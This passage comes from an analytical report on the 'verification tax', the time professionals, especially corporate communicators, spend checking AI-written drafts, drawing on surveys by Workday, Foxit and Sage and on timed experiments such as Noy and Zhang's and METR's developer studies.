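A colleague's draft would need much of this too. An executive has to approve a quotation whoever wrote it, and people also get figures wrong. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, studied newspaper corrections and found typical human mistakes, such as wrong units, that tests for AI hallucinations tend to ignore. (GPT-5.4 was not much help in finding such mistakes. It scored 52% on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms.)

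Most of the extra work is in tracing the claims. A colleague writing by hand would have started from the meter readings and the sustainability report, and would already know where most of the claims came from. The communicator starts from the finished text and has to work backwards to the sources. She also has to consider problems that hardly arise with a trusted colleague, such as a quotation from a charity that never commented. She may find a real quotation in two minutes, but if it was invented, she has no clear point at which to stop looking, and may have to go through the charity's website and press coverage and then phone the charity.

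Missing context is also harder to spot. A colleague who worked through the meter readings would probably have noticed that one mill disappears from them in 2023. The communicator hasn't seen the readings, and nothing in the draft points to the sale. People check the facts as they do research by hand, so when AI skips that research, part of the time it seems to save has to be spent on checking later.

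### Drafts arrive faster than people can evaluate them

An AI model can write the water statement in under a minute, but reading a law or reaching a charity takes as long as ever. Celik and Al-Hashimi call this mismatch "temporal asymmetry". In an extreme example they give, mathematicians were still working through OpenAI's long AI-generated manuscript on the Navier–Stokes equations when the company released more than 700 others, covering 372 families of problems.

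Fast drafting lengthens the queue because the same people now have more drafts to check, but it doesn't make any single check longer. *Managing Verification Debt* offers a second idea, the "cognitive gap", that better explains why one check is slow. This is the difference between the effort a check demands and the expertise and attention the checker has available. An expert may need minutes to check a claim that would take a novice days. For example, an environmental engineer would ask at once whether "water use" means all the water a factory takes in or only the part it doesn't return, while the communicator may not know there is a difference. AI makes this situation more common because it lets people produce confident text on subjects they know little about.

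Putting off the check can make it even slower, because people forget which statements came from evidence and which the AI suggested. But an unchecked draft does no harm while everyone treats it as a draft. Celik and Al-Hashimi say "verification debt" begins when someone bases a later claim or decision on an unchecked claim. If the 30% is wrong and has gone into the chief executive's speech and then into a presentation for investors, it has to be corrected in three places. Their commentary is about scientific research and measures none of these effects, but the same problem can easily arise in a communications department.

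### Polish is no longer a sign of care

Fahn and Li, in an essay on a University of Hong Kong website, argue that before AI, a document's length, polish and coherence were imperfect but informative signs of the effort behind it. A manager could skim a careful memo and save her attention for a sloppy one. AI can polish a memo with almost no human effort, so she now has to read both kinds closely. Fahn and Li call this extra work an "evaluation tax". Their example is a 237-page report by Deloitte Australia that cited nonexistent papers and misattributed a legal quotation. In October 2025 the firm agreed to refund part of its fee to the government.

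Experimental evidence supports the idea that polish is no longer a reliable sign of accuracy. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare human summaries of documents with summaries by five AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without telling them which was which. On a five-point scale, raters found the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent than the human ones, by 0.13 to 0.25 points, but found the human summaries more informative and more faithful to the source, by 0.17 to 0.51 points. The AI summaries had simpler sentences and a less varied vocabulary, which probably made them easier to read.

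The raters noticed these small gaps and ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. But they were scoring faithfulness as a separate question, which a busy executive approving a statement doesn't do.

Asking the AI for more drafts and choosing the one that reads best is not a good solution. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulates a judge picking the best of many candidates using scores that have a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality. The judge gets about half the improvement that a perfect judge would, and according to the paper's formula, this proportion is the same for ten drafts as for thousands. If how well a draft reads is an even weaker guide to its accuracy, the communicator gets a smaller share of the possible improvement.

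### Errors are rare but hard to predict

Suppose one of the communicator's dozen claims is wrong and she doesn't know which. If she checks six at random, she misses the error half the time, and if she checks ten, she still misses it one time in six. She therefore has to check all twelve. If AI models only got dates wrong, she could check the dates and skip the rest.

Past performance doesn't help her much in choosing. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated facts as current or a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, they clearly contradicted their earlier answers. Researchers at the Open Data Institute also found very high variance and a "long tail" of poor answers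 when they tested models on British government information.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) made the year's most detailed measurement in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. They gave six chatbots with web search 2,100 multiple-choice questions over two weeks in February. The questions were about details in BBC stories published the same day, in six languages. The chatbots answered 88% correctly on average. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with one error in about 22 questions, and GPT-5 made one in about seven.

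Multiple-choice questions make the chatbots look more accurate, because the right answer is always on the list. In a one-day test in April, they got 87% right with options and only 70% to 71% when they had to write the answer themselves. Communicators also have AI write text, so the error rate of nearly three in ten is the more relevant figure for fresh news. The rate is probably lower for most corporate statements, because communicators can often give the AI the documents it needs, while the test asked for very specific details that the chatbots had to find online.

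Suzgun and colleagues also sorted the errors by cause, and their results help explain why checking a link takes time. In more than 70% of the errors, the chatbot had either failed to find relevant material or used a source on the same subject with different details. In one case, the BBC's Hindi service had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language sources put the share at 10% to 12%. A checker who opened one of the English pages would find a real publication with the same number as the answer, and would discover the problem only if she asked whether the page measured the same thing. Another 23 errors came from dropping or misapplying a qualifier such as "proposed". Dropping that word from the water statement would turn a bill into a law.

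Suzgun and colleagues could tell little about whether an answer was right from whether it cited a source. GPT-5 cited a source in 98% of its answers but ranked fifth of six models for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often and ranked third. This is weak evidence because it covers only six models, but it gives a checker no reason to skip claims that have links.

Errors can also come from the prompt. When the researchers put a false detail in a question, accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. The most easily misled model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. If the communicator misremembers the year of the water target, the model may repeat her mistake in a well-written paragraph, and she may take that as confirmation.

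For work with documents, Liu and colleagues broke each summary into single claims and checked those claims against outside sources with four automated methods. On scales from 0 to 1, the human summaries scored an average of 0.04 to 0.13 higher than the AI summaries. Because human summaries also contain errors, this gap is a better measure of the extra checking that AI creates than the models' error rate alone.

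Tests with known falsehoods give mixed results. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28% of the time in January. In August, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reported on a test by NPR and NewsGuard in which popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines. The two tests used different claims, so they don't show that chatbots improved between January and August. Both tests are also less relevant to a corporate statement, which is more likely to contain a wrong figure than foreign propaganda.

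All the models named in these studies have newer successors, which probably make fewer mistakes. DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) reported that 45% of AI answers misrepresented the news, but that figure is older still and is weak evidence about current tools. Fewer errors don't make the remaining ones easier to find, though. At Gemini 3 Flash's rate of one error in 22, a checker would find no mistakes in the first 20 claims about 40% of the time. She might reasonably feel she could stop checking, even though the 21st claim would be as likely to be wrong as the first.

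### Someone has to answer for the result

How much people check a text also depends on what happens to the person who signs it if it is wrong. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) compares professions on this point. Doctors still review AI-written discharge summaries because errors could harm patients. Lawyers check AI-written briefs because courts have punished colleagues who filed invented citations, and the risk of punishment outweighs the effort of checking.

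This is too optimistic about what lawyers do, as the Sullivan & Cromwell case shows, but it explains well why a careful organisation doesn't relax its checks each time a better model comes out. If the false water claim reaches investors, the company can't blame the AI.

The chief communications officer answers for her staff's work whether they write it by hand or with AI, but she can take less of an AI draft on trust. She may give a light read to a writer who has been reliable for ten years, because she knows how that writer works and can ask about anything that looks odd. With an AI draft, she depends on the communicator's check. If she can't see what the communicator checked, she has to trust that check blindly or repeat some of it.

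### Which tasks are hardest to check

The causes above don't affect all communications work equally. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, sorts tasks by two properties. Novelty is the share of decisions in a task where the AI can't predict what the person wants. Verifiability is how far software can check the result automatically. Liang combines them in a formula for human effort per decision, where ν is novelty and v is verifiability, both between 0 and 1:

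Effort = ν(1 − 0.8v) + 0.05(1 − v) + 0.02

The first term is the effort of telling the AI what to do, which falls if the AI can test and correct its own work. The second is human checking, and the third is coordination. One unit is the effort of specifying one novel decision.

The table shows a communications task for each of Liang's four cells, followed by the human effort for 100 decisions. Novelty is set at 5% or 80%, and verifiability at 10% or 90%.

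| | Easy to check automatically | Hard to check automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Updating an earnings notice from an approved table of figures: 4 | Announcing a new manager in the usual format: 11 |
| Novel | Inventing email subject lines that software tests on readers: 25 | Responding to the company's first data breach: 80 |

If software could check the breach statement perfectly, the effort would fall from 80 to 18. It wouldn't fall to zero because, as Liang argues, people can know that an output is wrong without knowing what the correct one is. Software might confirm every fact about the breach, but somebody would still have to decide how much to admit before the investigation ends. A statement with twice as many such decisions would still take twice the effort. Liang expects human effort to stop growing with the size of the task only for routine work that software can check.

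This conclusion depends on five assumptions:

- The decisions in a task are roughly independent.
- Each decision is either novel or routine.
- Checking means inspecting the output.
- The person knows what she wants.
- The AI doesn't learn during the task.

Liang admits that the proportional growth follows almost directly from these assumptions, and that the prediction most likely to be wrong is that effort is either proportional or constant, never in between. In communications, the independence assumption looks weakest. For example, the company's decision to disclose that it sold the mill settles several sentences at once.

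The numbers are also assumptions, and the one for checking seems too low for factual texts. Liang assumes that checking a decision takes a twentieth of the effort of specifying one. In the earlier press-release example, checking took more than twice as long as prompting. If checking a decision took as much effort as specifying it, the total effort for the manager's announcement would rise from 11 to 97. A routine text can therefore take a lot of effort to check if it is full of facts.

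Most communications work probably belongs in the right-hand column. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* finds checkers that need few resources, are reliable and are hard to fool only in formal domains, such as mathematical proofs, running code and the rules of games. Fahn and Li also argue that most office work depends too much on judgment and context for software to verify it fully.

### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

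Liang treats checking as one part of the effort in a task, while Catalini, Hui and Wu price it separately in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In simplified form, their two costs are:

- Cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)
- Cost to verify = checker's wage × feedback time / checker's experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether work is right, from milliseconds for an error in computer code to years for a venture capital investment. An organisation can safely automate a task if automating it costs less than a human's wage and verifying the work costs no more than the organisation has budgeted for checking.

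The two tests give four zones. Tasks that pass both are in the "Safe Industrial Zone". The 30% figure in the water statement probably belongs there, because people can quickly check it against the meter readings. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify are in the "Runaway Risk Zone". A promise that the company will halve its water use by 2035 could fall there, since AI can write it in seconds but nobody will know for years whether the company kept it. Work that AI can't yet do cheaply is in the "Human Artisan Zone" if people can verify it and the "Pure Tacit Zone" if they can't.

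The formula also shows why having an expert do the check may not save money. Suppose a junior communicator earns $40 an hour and needs three hours to check a statement, so the check costs $120. A specialist with three times the experience needs one hour but charges $150, so the check is faster but costs $30 more. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect this problem to grow if the wages of experienced checkers rise faster than their speed.

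Their cost to verify includes the risk the checker carries until the truth comes out, unlike the checking time in the earlier sum for net savings. A promise for 2035 therefore has a very high cost to verify in their model, even if reading it takes a minute. That makes the model more useful for deciding which work to give to AI than for estimating how long a communicator's check will take.

Their main conclusion is that AI will be able to do more and more work that people can't afford to verify. This depends heavily on how the cost to automate and the cost to verify behave. More computing power directly lowers the first but not the second. Human experience fades without practice, and automation takes away junior work, as Frey also fears. AI checkers are a poor substitute for people, because they may share the blind spots of the AI that did the work. The core model treats wages and checking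 budgets as fixed inputs.

The assumption about computing power is the most questionable. Catalini, Hui and Wu themselves recommend better records and monitoring to shorten feedback times, and AI could help build both. If these tools lowered the cost of verifying work as fast as AI lowers the cost of producing it, the gap would not have to widen. That could happen fairly soon for figures in a company database, but communicators have no tool today for checking whether a promise for 2035 will be kept.

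## What workers in other fields say they spend on checking

In four surveys, workers outside communications reported how long they spend checking or fixing AI work, which most surveys of communicators left out. The answers range from just over an hour a week to nearly 13 hours. The surveys counted quite different things, and some jobs involve more checking than others, though differences between jobs alone are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

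### Repairing what colleagues send

Workday (2026), which sells software for human resources and finance departments, reported in January that employees lose 37% of the time they save with AI to fixing poor output. The figure comes from its *Beyond Productivity*, for which Hanover Research surveyed 3,200 people online in November 2025. All of them worked full time for organisations with revenue of at least $100 million and used AI or came across it in their daily work. Half were directors or above.

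Respondents estimated how much time AI saves them each week on their own tasks, and how long they spend "clarifying, correcting, or rewriting low-quality AI outputs received from others". Workday took the midpoint of each answer range, added up the hours and divided the second total by the first to get 37%. The figure therefore leaves out the time people spend checking their own AI drafts, though the words "received from others" appear only in the methodology at the end of the report.

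The 37% figure is still useful for an organisation as a whole, because the total should include both the time the colleague saved by sending poor slides and the time the manager lost fixing them. But it leaves out the checks people make on their own drafts, and probably the checks on colleagues' drafts that turn out to be fine. So if the estimates are roughly right, the full verification tax at these organisations is higher than 37%. The hours lost are fairly small. Workday estimates that a "highly engaged" employee loses 1.5 weeks a year, or about 75 minutes a week.

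Workday also reports that only 14% of employees "consistently achieve net-positive outcomes" from AI. This is hard to reconcile with the 77% who said AI had made them more productive, or with an average loss of 37% of the time saved, which still leaves a net gain. The 14% are probably the people Workday classed as saving a lot of time and fixing little. Someone who saves six hours a week and spends three fixing AI's work would not be in that group, even though she gains three hours.

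Workday blames the rework on "generic tools", a convenient culprit for a company that sells AI built into its own specialised software.

### What scientists keep of seven hours

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, examined the checks people make on AI output they use themselves. Its survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain found that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put into more research. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, points out that frequent AI users may be overrepresented because the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels.

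Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) gives the first figure as 88%. The median scientist in this group therefore spends between a tenth and a quarter of the saved time on checking. If she saves seven hours, she spends between about 40 minutes and an hour and three-quarters checking, and keeps at least five hours. The average share must be at least about 16%, and is probably a good deal higher, because some scientists may spend half or more of their saved time on checking.

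These percentages cover only scientists who said AI saves them time, so they may well leave out those whose checks cancel the whole saving. The estimates also miss checks that nobody has done yet. Hall reports that 41% of the scientists had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Some of these presumably came from AI, and testing them could take months.

Google sells AI, so it benefits from a finding that AI saves a lot of time. The figures on checking are less favorable to AI, which makes them slightly more credible. Codreanu told Gamble he was surprised by "the sheer size of the verification tax".

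### Is the saving before or after checking?

A scientist who says that AI saves her seven hours may already have subtracted the time she spends checking its work. THE Journal's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) describes the seven hours as the average among researchers who reported "net time savings", which suggests that she has. If so, she keeps all seven hours. If she spends 1.75 hours checking, for example, AI saves her 8.75 hours before checking, and her verification tax is 20%.

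This makes little difference for the scientists, but it could reverse the result of a survey by Foxit, which makes PDF software. TechRadar's *The verification economy is redefining productivity*, written by Foxit's head of marketing, presents the survey's findings as the start of a "verification economy", in which work shifts from writing documents to checking them. The article recommends field-specific AI and documents that are easy to trace and validate, which is close to what Foxit sells.

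Foxit's *Research Finds 89% of Executives Say AI Boosts Productivity* (2026) describes a Sapio Research survey of 1,000 office workers and 400 senior executives in the United States and Britain. The executives estimated that AI saves them 4.6 hours a week and that they spend four hours and 20 minutes checking its output, which leaves a net saving of 16 minutes. The office workers reported saving 3.6 hours and spending three hours and 50 minutes on checking, a net loss of 14 minutes. Checking uses up 94% of the time saved for the executives and 106% for the office workers.

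Foxit contrasts these results with how people feel about AI, which 89% of the executives and 79% of the office workers said made them more productive. But the hours are also people's own estimates, so they don't show how AI performs any more than the feelings do.

A survey could wrongly show that AI loses people time, as the example of the communicator with the invented press release illustrates. If asked how much time AI saves her, she might well say 47 minutes, because she finishes that much earlier even with the checks included. If then asked how long she spends checking and repairing, she would say 58 minutes. Subtracting the second answer from the first would count the checking twice and wrongly suggest that AI makes her 11 minutes slower.

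If all of Foxit's respondents answered this way, their verification tax would be about half of the gross saving, but probably only some did. Foxit's *The State of Document Intelligence Report* also found that 68% of executives reported restructuring or changes in headcount as a result of AI. That would be a strange response to a net saving of 16 minutes a week, which suggests that executives, at least, save more than that, though companies sometimes restructure in the hope of future savings.

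The differences between Foxit's groups are not worth much attention. Gaetano reports that American respondents lost ten minutes a week while British ones gained two. People can't estimate their working week to within ten minutes, and an average of several hundred rough guesses could easily be off by that much.

The table shows each survey's result as a share of the gross saving under both readings. Workday's share is the same in both columns because people are unlikely to subtract time spent on colleagues' work from their own savings.

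| Survey | Time saved per week | Checking or repair per week | Tax if "saved" means before checking | Tax if "saved" means after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codreanu and colleagues, scientist in the middle of the range | Nearly 7 hours | 10–25% of the time saved | 10–25% | 9–20% |
| Workday, repair of others' output only | 1–7 hours for 85% of employees | About 75 minutes for "highly engaged" employees | 37% | 37% |
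| Foxit, executives | 4 h 36 min | 4 h 20 min | 94% | 49% |
| Foxit, office workers | 3 h 36 min | 3 h 50 min | 106% | 52% |

Checking cancels out all the time saved only for Foxit's office workers, and only on the first reading. In the other results it cancels out part of the time saved, though nearly all of it for Foxit's executives on the first reading. These figures are averages or midpoints, so many office workers would still save time overall even on the first reading.

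### Nearly 13 hours a week in finance

The largest number of hours comes from a survey of finance. It isn't in the table because it has no matching figure for the time saved. The accounting-software company Sage paid the research firm IDC to interview 2,275 senior finance decision-makers and "influencers" by phone in February 2026, all at companies with 20 to 1,999 employees. According to Sage's *Finance leaders demand AI transparency as 71% reject unexplained decisions* (2026), finance professionals spend nearly 13 hours a week "reconstructing, validating, and defending AI outputs", with 48% spending at least 15 hours and 19% at least 30.

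Few of these people spend close to the average. The 19% who spend at least 30 hours a week and the 29% who spend between 15 and 30 would bring the average to at least ten hours even if everyone else spent none. The other 52% must therefore average less than six hours. So if the figures are right, about half of senior finance staff spend two days a week or more on AI output, while the rest typically spend less than one.

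It is hard to believe that almost one in five senior finance people spend 30 hours a week, three-quarters of a normal working week, on checks that AI made necessary. They were already reconciling accounts, reviewing other people's entries and defending figures to auditors before they had AI. Suppose a financial controller used to spend ten hours a week reviewing accounts prepared by her staff, and now spends 13 reviewing accounts prepared by AI. She can truthfully answer 13, but only three of those hours reduce the time AI saves her. Sage's release gives no figure for the same work before AI, so we can't tell how many of the hours are extra. Some leaders may also have answered for their whole team.

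Another finance survey makes it more likely that the 13 hours include a lot of work people already did before AI. Gaetano cites a poll by Insightsoftware, which sells accounting and reporting tools, in which most respondents saved between one and five hours a week with AI. If Sage's respondents saved that much before checking and the 13 hours were all extra, they would be losing at least eight hours a week on average. A company would probably notice that and stop using the tool. The Insightsoftware respondents also gave milder answers about checking, with 20% saying AI frequently creates extra work for them and 63% saying it sometimes does.

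The scientists' survey has the same problem in some fields. Gamble reports that researchers in health and the life sciences spend the highest share of their saved time on validation. For them, validation can mean testing a prediction in a laboratory, which a biologist would also have to do for a prediction she made without AI.

In one question, IDC did ask how much of the expected productivity gain is lost to working out how an AI model reached its conclusions, so that finance staff can explain them to others. Gaetano reports that this work takes more than a quarter of the expected gain for 26% of respondents and more than half for 22%. These are probably separate groups, since otherwise only 4% would fall between a quarter and a half. If so, 48% lose more than a quarter of the expected gain to explanation alone. Because the loss is measured against the expected gain, it could be a larger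 share of the actual one. A finance director who expected to save ten hours but saved only four, then spent three on explanations, could report a loss of 30%, although she had lost three-quarters of what she saved.

Even accurate output can take a long time to check in finance, because a controller who confirms that a figure is right may still need to explain to an auditor where it came from. In the same survey, 71% said they would reject a tool that was 99% accurate but couldn't explain its answers, and Gaetano adds that just 4% cared only about whether the final result was accurate. Communicators probably face less of this, because a journalist who receives a correct figure rarely asks how the company's software calculated it, though a regulator might.

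Sage's commercial interest is unusually clear. It advertises AI with explainable outputs and complete traceability, and the survey included a question about how much switching to "glass box" AI, which shows its reasoning, would improve a vendor's standing. The sample figures also conflict. According to the release, 63% of respondents were in North America, but Permenter and Bindels (2026) give 1,045 of 2,275, or 46%, in *The Emerging Economics of Agentic AI in the Finance Function*, IDC's own brief on the survey, so one of the figures must be wrong. This doesn't directly affect the hours, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact percentages.

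### Who checks the most

Of the four surveys, only Workday's gives much detail on who does the fixing. Workday sorted people into four groups by how much time they save with AI and how much they spend fixing its output. In one group that does a lot of fixing, the "Low-Return Optimists", 62% use AI every day, compared with 46% of all employees. Kazmaier, a Workday executive, likewise says the most frequent users put the most time back into verifying AI work.

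Frequent users can spend more time checking without losing a larger share of the time AI saves them. Someone who produces five times as many AI drafts and checks each one as carefully will spend five times as long on checking, but she will also save five times as much time. After checking, the Low-Return Optimists may still save more time than colleagues who hardly use AI.

Workday also reports on one page that 77% of this group check AI output with more rigour than human work, but two pages later that 77% check it with "the same or more rigor". The first version would be good evidence of extra checking, but the second is much weaker because it could include a lot of people who treat an AI draft exactly like a colleague's.

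People aged 25 to 34 make up 46% of the Low-Return Optimists, and Workday concludes that younger employees carry a disproportionate burden. Testing that conclusion requires knowing their share of the whole sample, which the methodology doesn't include. There is still some support for it, because 71% of the people who save a lot of time and fix little are aged 35 to 44, which leaves at most 29% aged 25 to 34. More experienced workers may find mistakes faster, or may pass poor drafts to younger colleagues to fix.

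HR staff are the largest occupational group among the Low-Return Optimists, at 38%. Workday attributes this to their work, which includes communications and compliance-sensitive processes where "good enough" rarely suffices. It would be risky to predict what communicators experience from either HR or marketing staff. The HR work Workday describes sounds a lot like internal communication, but marketing staff also work closely with communicators, and they are concentrated, along with IT staff, among the people who save a lot of time and fix little. The HR figure also has the same weakness as the age figure, because HR staff may have made up a large part of a sample collected for a company that sells HR software.

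### Where people's estimates go wrong

All four surveys depend on people's estimates of their own time, and the errors don't all point the same way.

People probably overestimate the time they save. In experiments that timed people, some felt faster with AI while they worked more slowly. If the communicator with the press release remembers that it used to take 150 minutes, when it really took 120, her gross saving appears to be 135 minutes instead of 105, and her verification tax appears to be 43% instead of 55%.

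Checking time is harder to judge because people can err in both directions. They forget the small checks they make while doing something else, such as looking up the spelling of a name while editing, and this makes the tax look too small. But they remember a draft that took all afternoon to repair, and they may count checks they have always done, both of which make the tax look too large. A finance leader interviewed by phone also has some reason to sound diligent, since it would be awkward for someone who signs the accounts to admit to mostly skimming.

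Surveys of current AI users miss anyone who gave up AI because checking it took too long. This particularly affects Workday's survey, which required some contact with AI at work, and the scientists' figures, which cover only people who save time. Using the midpoint of an answer range introduces another error. If the range is one to five hours a week, someone who spends one hour on repairs is counted as spending three, and so is someone who spends five.

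Workday's 37% and the scientists' shares are more likely to understate the verification tax than overstate it, because they leave out some of the checking or some of the people who lost the most. Sage's hours are almost certainly too high as a measure of the extra checking AI creates. Foxit's shares are probably too high as well, if a fair number of its respondents had already subtracted their checking.

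Records of what people do don't rely on memory, but they have gaps. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the same kind of task needed greater expertise. This measure counts requests, so a quick "are you sure?" counts the same as an hour of corrections. It also misses checks made outside the chat, so a scientist who spent an afternoon in the library confirming an answer would appear not to have checked it.

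## What experiments and work records show

An experiment that times tasks from start to finish doesn't depend on anyone's memory, and its total includes any time people spend checking. Such studies can show whether AI saves time overall in a particular job, with a particular generation of models. They seldom give the size of the verification tax, because a single total doesn't show how much of the time went on checking.

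### Writing

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, by the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, describes the experiment closest to a communicator's work, though it took place in January and February 2023 and is old by AI standards. Noy and Zhang paid 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, to write two short texts each. The tasks, which included press releases and delicate emails, were meant to take 20 to 30 minutes each. After the first text, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second. Professionals in the same occupations graded the texts without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

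The control group took 27 minutes on average. The ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less, a saving of 40%, and got better grades. However, a fifth of the ChatGPT group chose not to use it, and 10% to 20% of the control group used it anyway. After adjusting for this, the estimated saving from using ChatGPT is roughly 16 to 18 minutes.

Hardly anyone in the ChatGPT group checked its output much. A third reported submitting its first answer unedited. Another 53% reported editing it, but they were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in the text, and most of the edits Noy and Zhang looked at were superficial, such as filling in a placeholder. People who spent longer on the text after pasting did not get better grades.

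This was sensible, since the bonuses depended on the grades and the tasks didn't require precise factual accuracy. A press release with an invented figure could earn full marks. Noy and Zhang considered requiring such accuracy, but thought it would make the tasks artificial or take too much of the evaluators' time.

The 40% is therefore closer to a gross saving than a net one. A communicator who saved 17 minutes on a press release would lose all of it if the release contained 12 factual claims and each took an extra 90 seconds to check. Noy and Zhang expected fact-checking to reduce the saving in real jobs, though they thought ChatGPT would often still be useful.

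The experiment also suggests that people misjudge how long they spend editing. In a March 2023 draft, Noy and Zhang (2023) reported that participants said they spent about a quarter of their time editing without ChatGPT and more than half with it. For a text that takes 16 minutes, that would be over eight minutes of editing, but the minute-by-minute snapshots show far less activity after pasting. Some of the additional editing may be real, since people could have edited inside ChatGPT or written the text themselves.

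Newer studies of writing don't fill the gap. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports that AI cut the time needed to draft summaries for drug applications by 97%. That figure covers only the first draft, and the paper warns that the AI's wordiness hides critical information and wastes reviewers' time. The net saving after review could therefore be almost any size, or even negative.

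*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment in which law students with GPT-4 finished realistic legal tasks 22% faster on average. One task was to write a section of an employee handbook, which an internal communications team might also do. The time saving was smaller than in Noy and Zhang's study, which fits the idea that writing takes longer when details matter. This is only weak support, because the two studies used different people, tasks and models.

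In the randomized experiment in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants supplied details for a text, such as where the couple met if they were writing wedding vows, and an AI model then wrote a draft from those details. The researchers chose this design to study how people fix an AI draft's style rather than its facts. Communicators can similarly give the AI approved figures and quotations, but they still have to confirm that the draft uses them correctly.

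### Customer support

Frey's example of a job where AI clearly helps comes from *Generative AI at Work*, by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They studied a company that gradually gave its support agents an AI assistant, which suggested replies during customer chats. This let them compare agents who had the assistant with agents who were still waiting for it. The assistant used a model from the GPT-3 family, which was even older than the technology in Noy and Zhang's experiment. According to an online fact-check, *R0007/2026-03-19/C010* (2026), the sample in the published version was 5,172 agents.

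Agents became nearly 14% more productive on average, according to a summary quoted on the website Lenz. The least skilled and least experienced improved by 35%, while the most experienced gained nothing or did slightly worse. If an agent solves 14% more problems an hour, she spends about 12% less time on each. That time includes reading the AI's suggestions, so the 12% is a net saving for the agent.

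Checking probably takes little time in customer support because a suggested reply is short and the agent already knows what the customer asked. If the reply is wrong, the customer will often say so within minutes, whereas a communicator who sends a newspaper a wrong figure may not hear about it until the story is out. Support work is therefore a better guide to checking answers to routine internal questions, such as how to book a parking space, than to checking a press statement.

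The results for experienced agents also fit the earlier sum. An agent who already knows the answer saves very little time from the AI's suggestion but still has to read it. Writing seems to be different, because even a skilled writer has to produce the sentences. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, people with high grades on their first text still saved about ten minutes on the second, although they weren't checking its facts.

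### Programmers who thought they were faster

Frey's contrasting example comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developers could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

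The developers believed AI had made them 20% more productive, according to Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, in an interview LaMontagne reports in *AI and Productivity*. At that rate, a task that takes an hour by hand would take 50 minutes with AI, but it actually took about 71.

An error that large could hide a verification tax of more than 100%, though some of the extra time may have gone on prompting and waiting for the AI. Some of the two-thirds of communicators who told Ragan that AI saves them time may also be losing time without noticing. The share who spend all the time they save on checking may therefore be higher than the 30% upper limit given earlier.

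METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks with newer tools, including agents that can carry out several steps on their own. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, published the results in February:

| | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
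|---|---|---|
| First experiment | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the newer results rules out a slowdown. But Becker and colleagues think the true savings are probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, which would have shown a large saving. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also made developers more selective.

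Task times also became less reliable, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running and had trouble saying how long a task had taken. A communicator who answers email while AI drafts a report would have the same difficulty. Some developers also said that the quality of their finished work differed when they used AI, so the times with and without AI aren't always for comparable work.

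METR nevertheless concludes in its February 2026 progress report that newer models speed developers up meaningfully. The direction seems right, but the size of the gain is very uncertain. The experiment makes it hard to use the 19% slowdown as evidence about tools in late 2026.

Developers' own estimates are much higher. The median respondent to METR's (2026) survey on AI use reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first experiment was measuring a slowdown. These results don't directly contradict each other, because value isn't the same as speed and the people were different. METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they had the earlier gap between felt and measured speed in mind.

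METR's latest experiment, a pilot called *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (published 30 November 2026), compares two generations of AI rather than work with and without AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for training a model, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

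This is a big improvement from a change of model alone, and those hours include any checking people did. But part of the checking is unusually easy in this task, since anyone can run the program and time it. A better model might shorten work on a press statement much less, because there is no similarly easy test of whether a quotation is genuine.

### More code, but not many more releases

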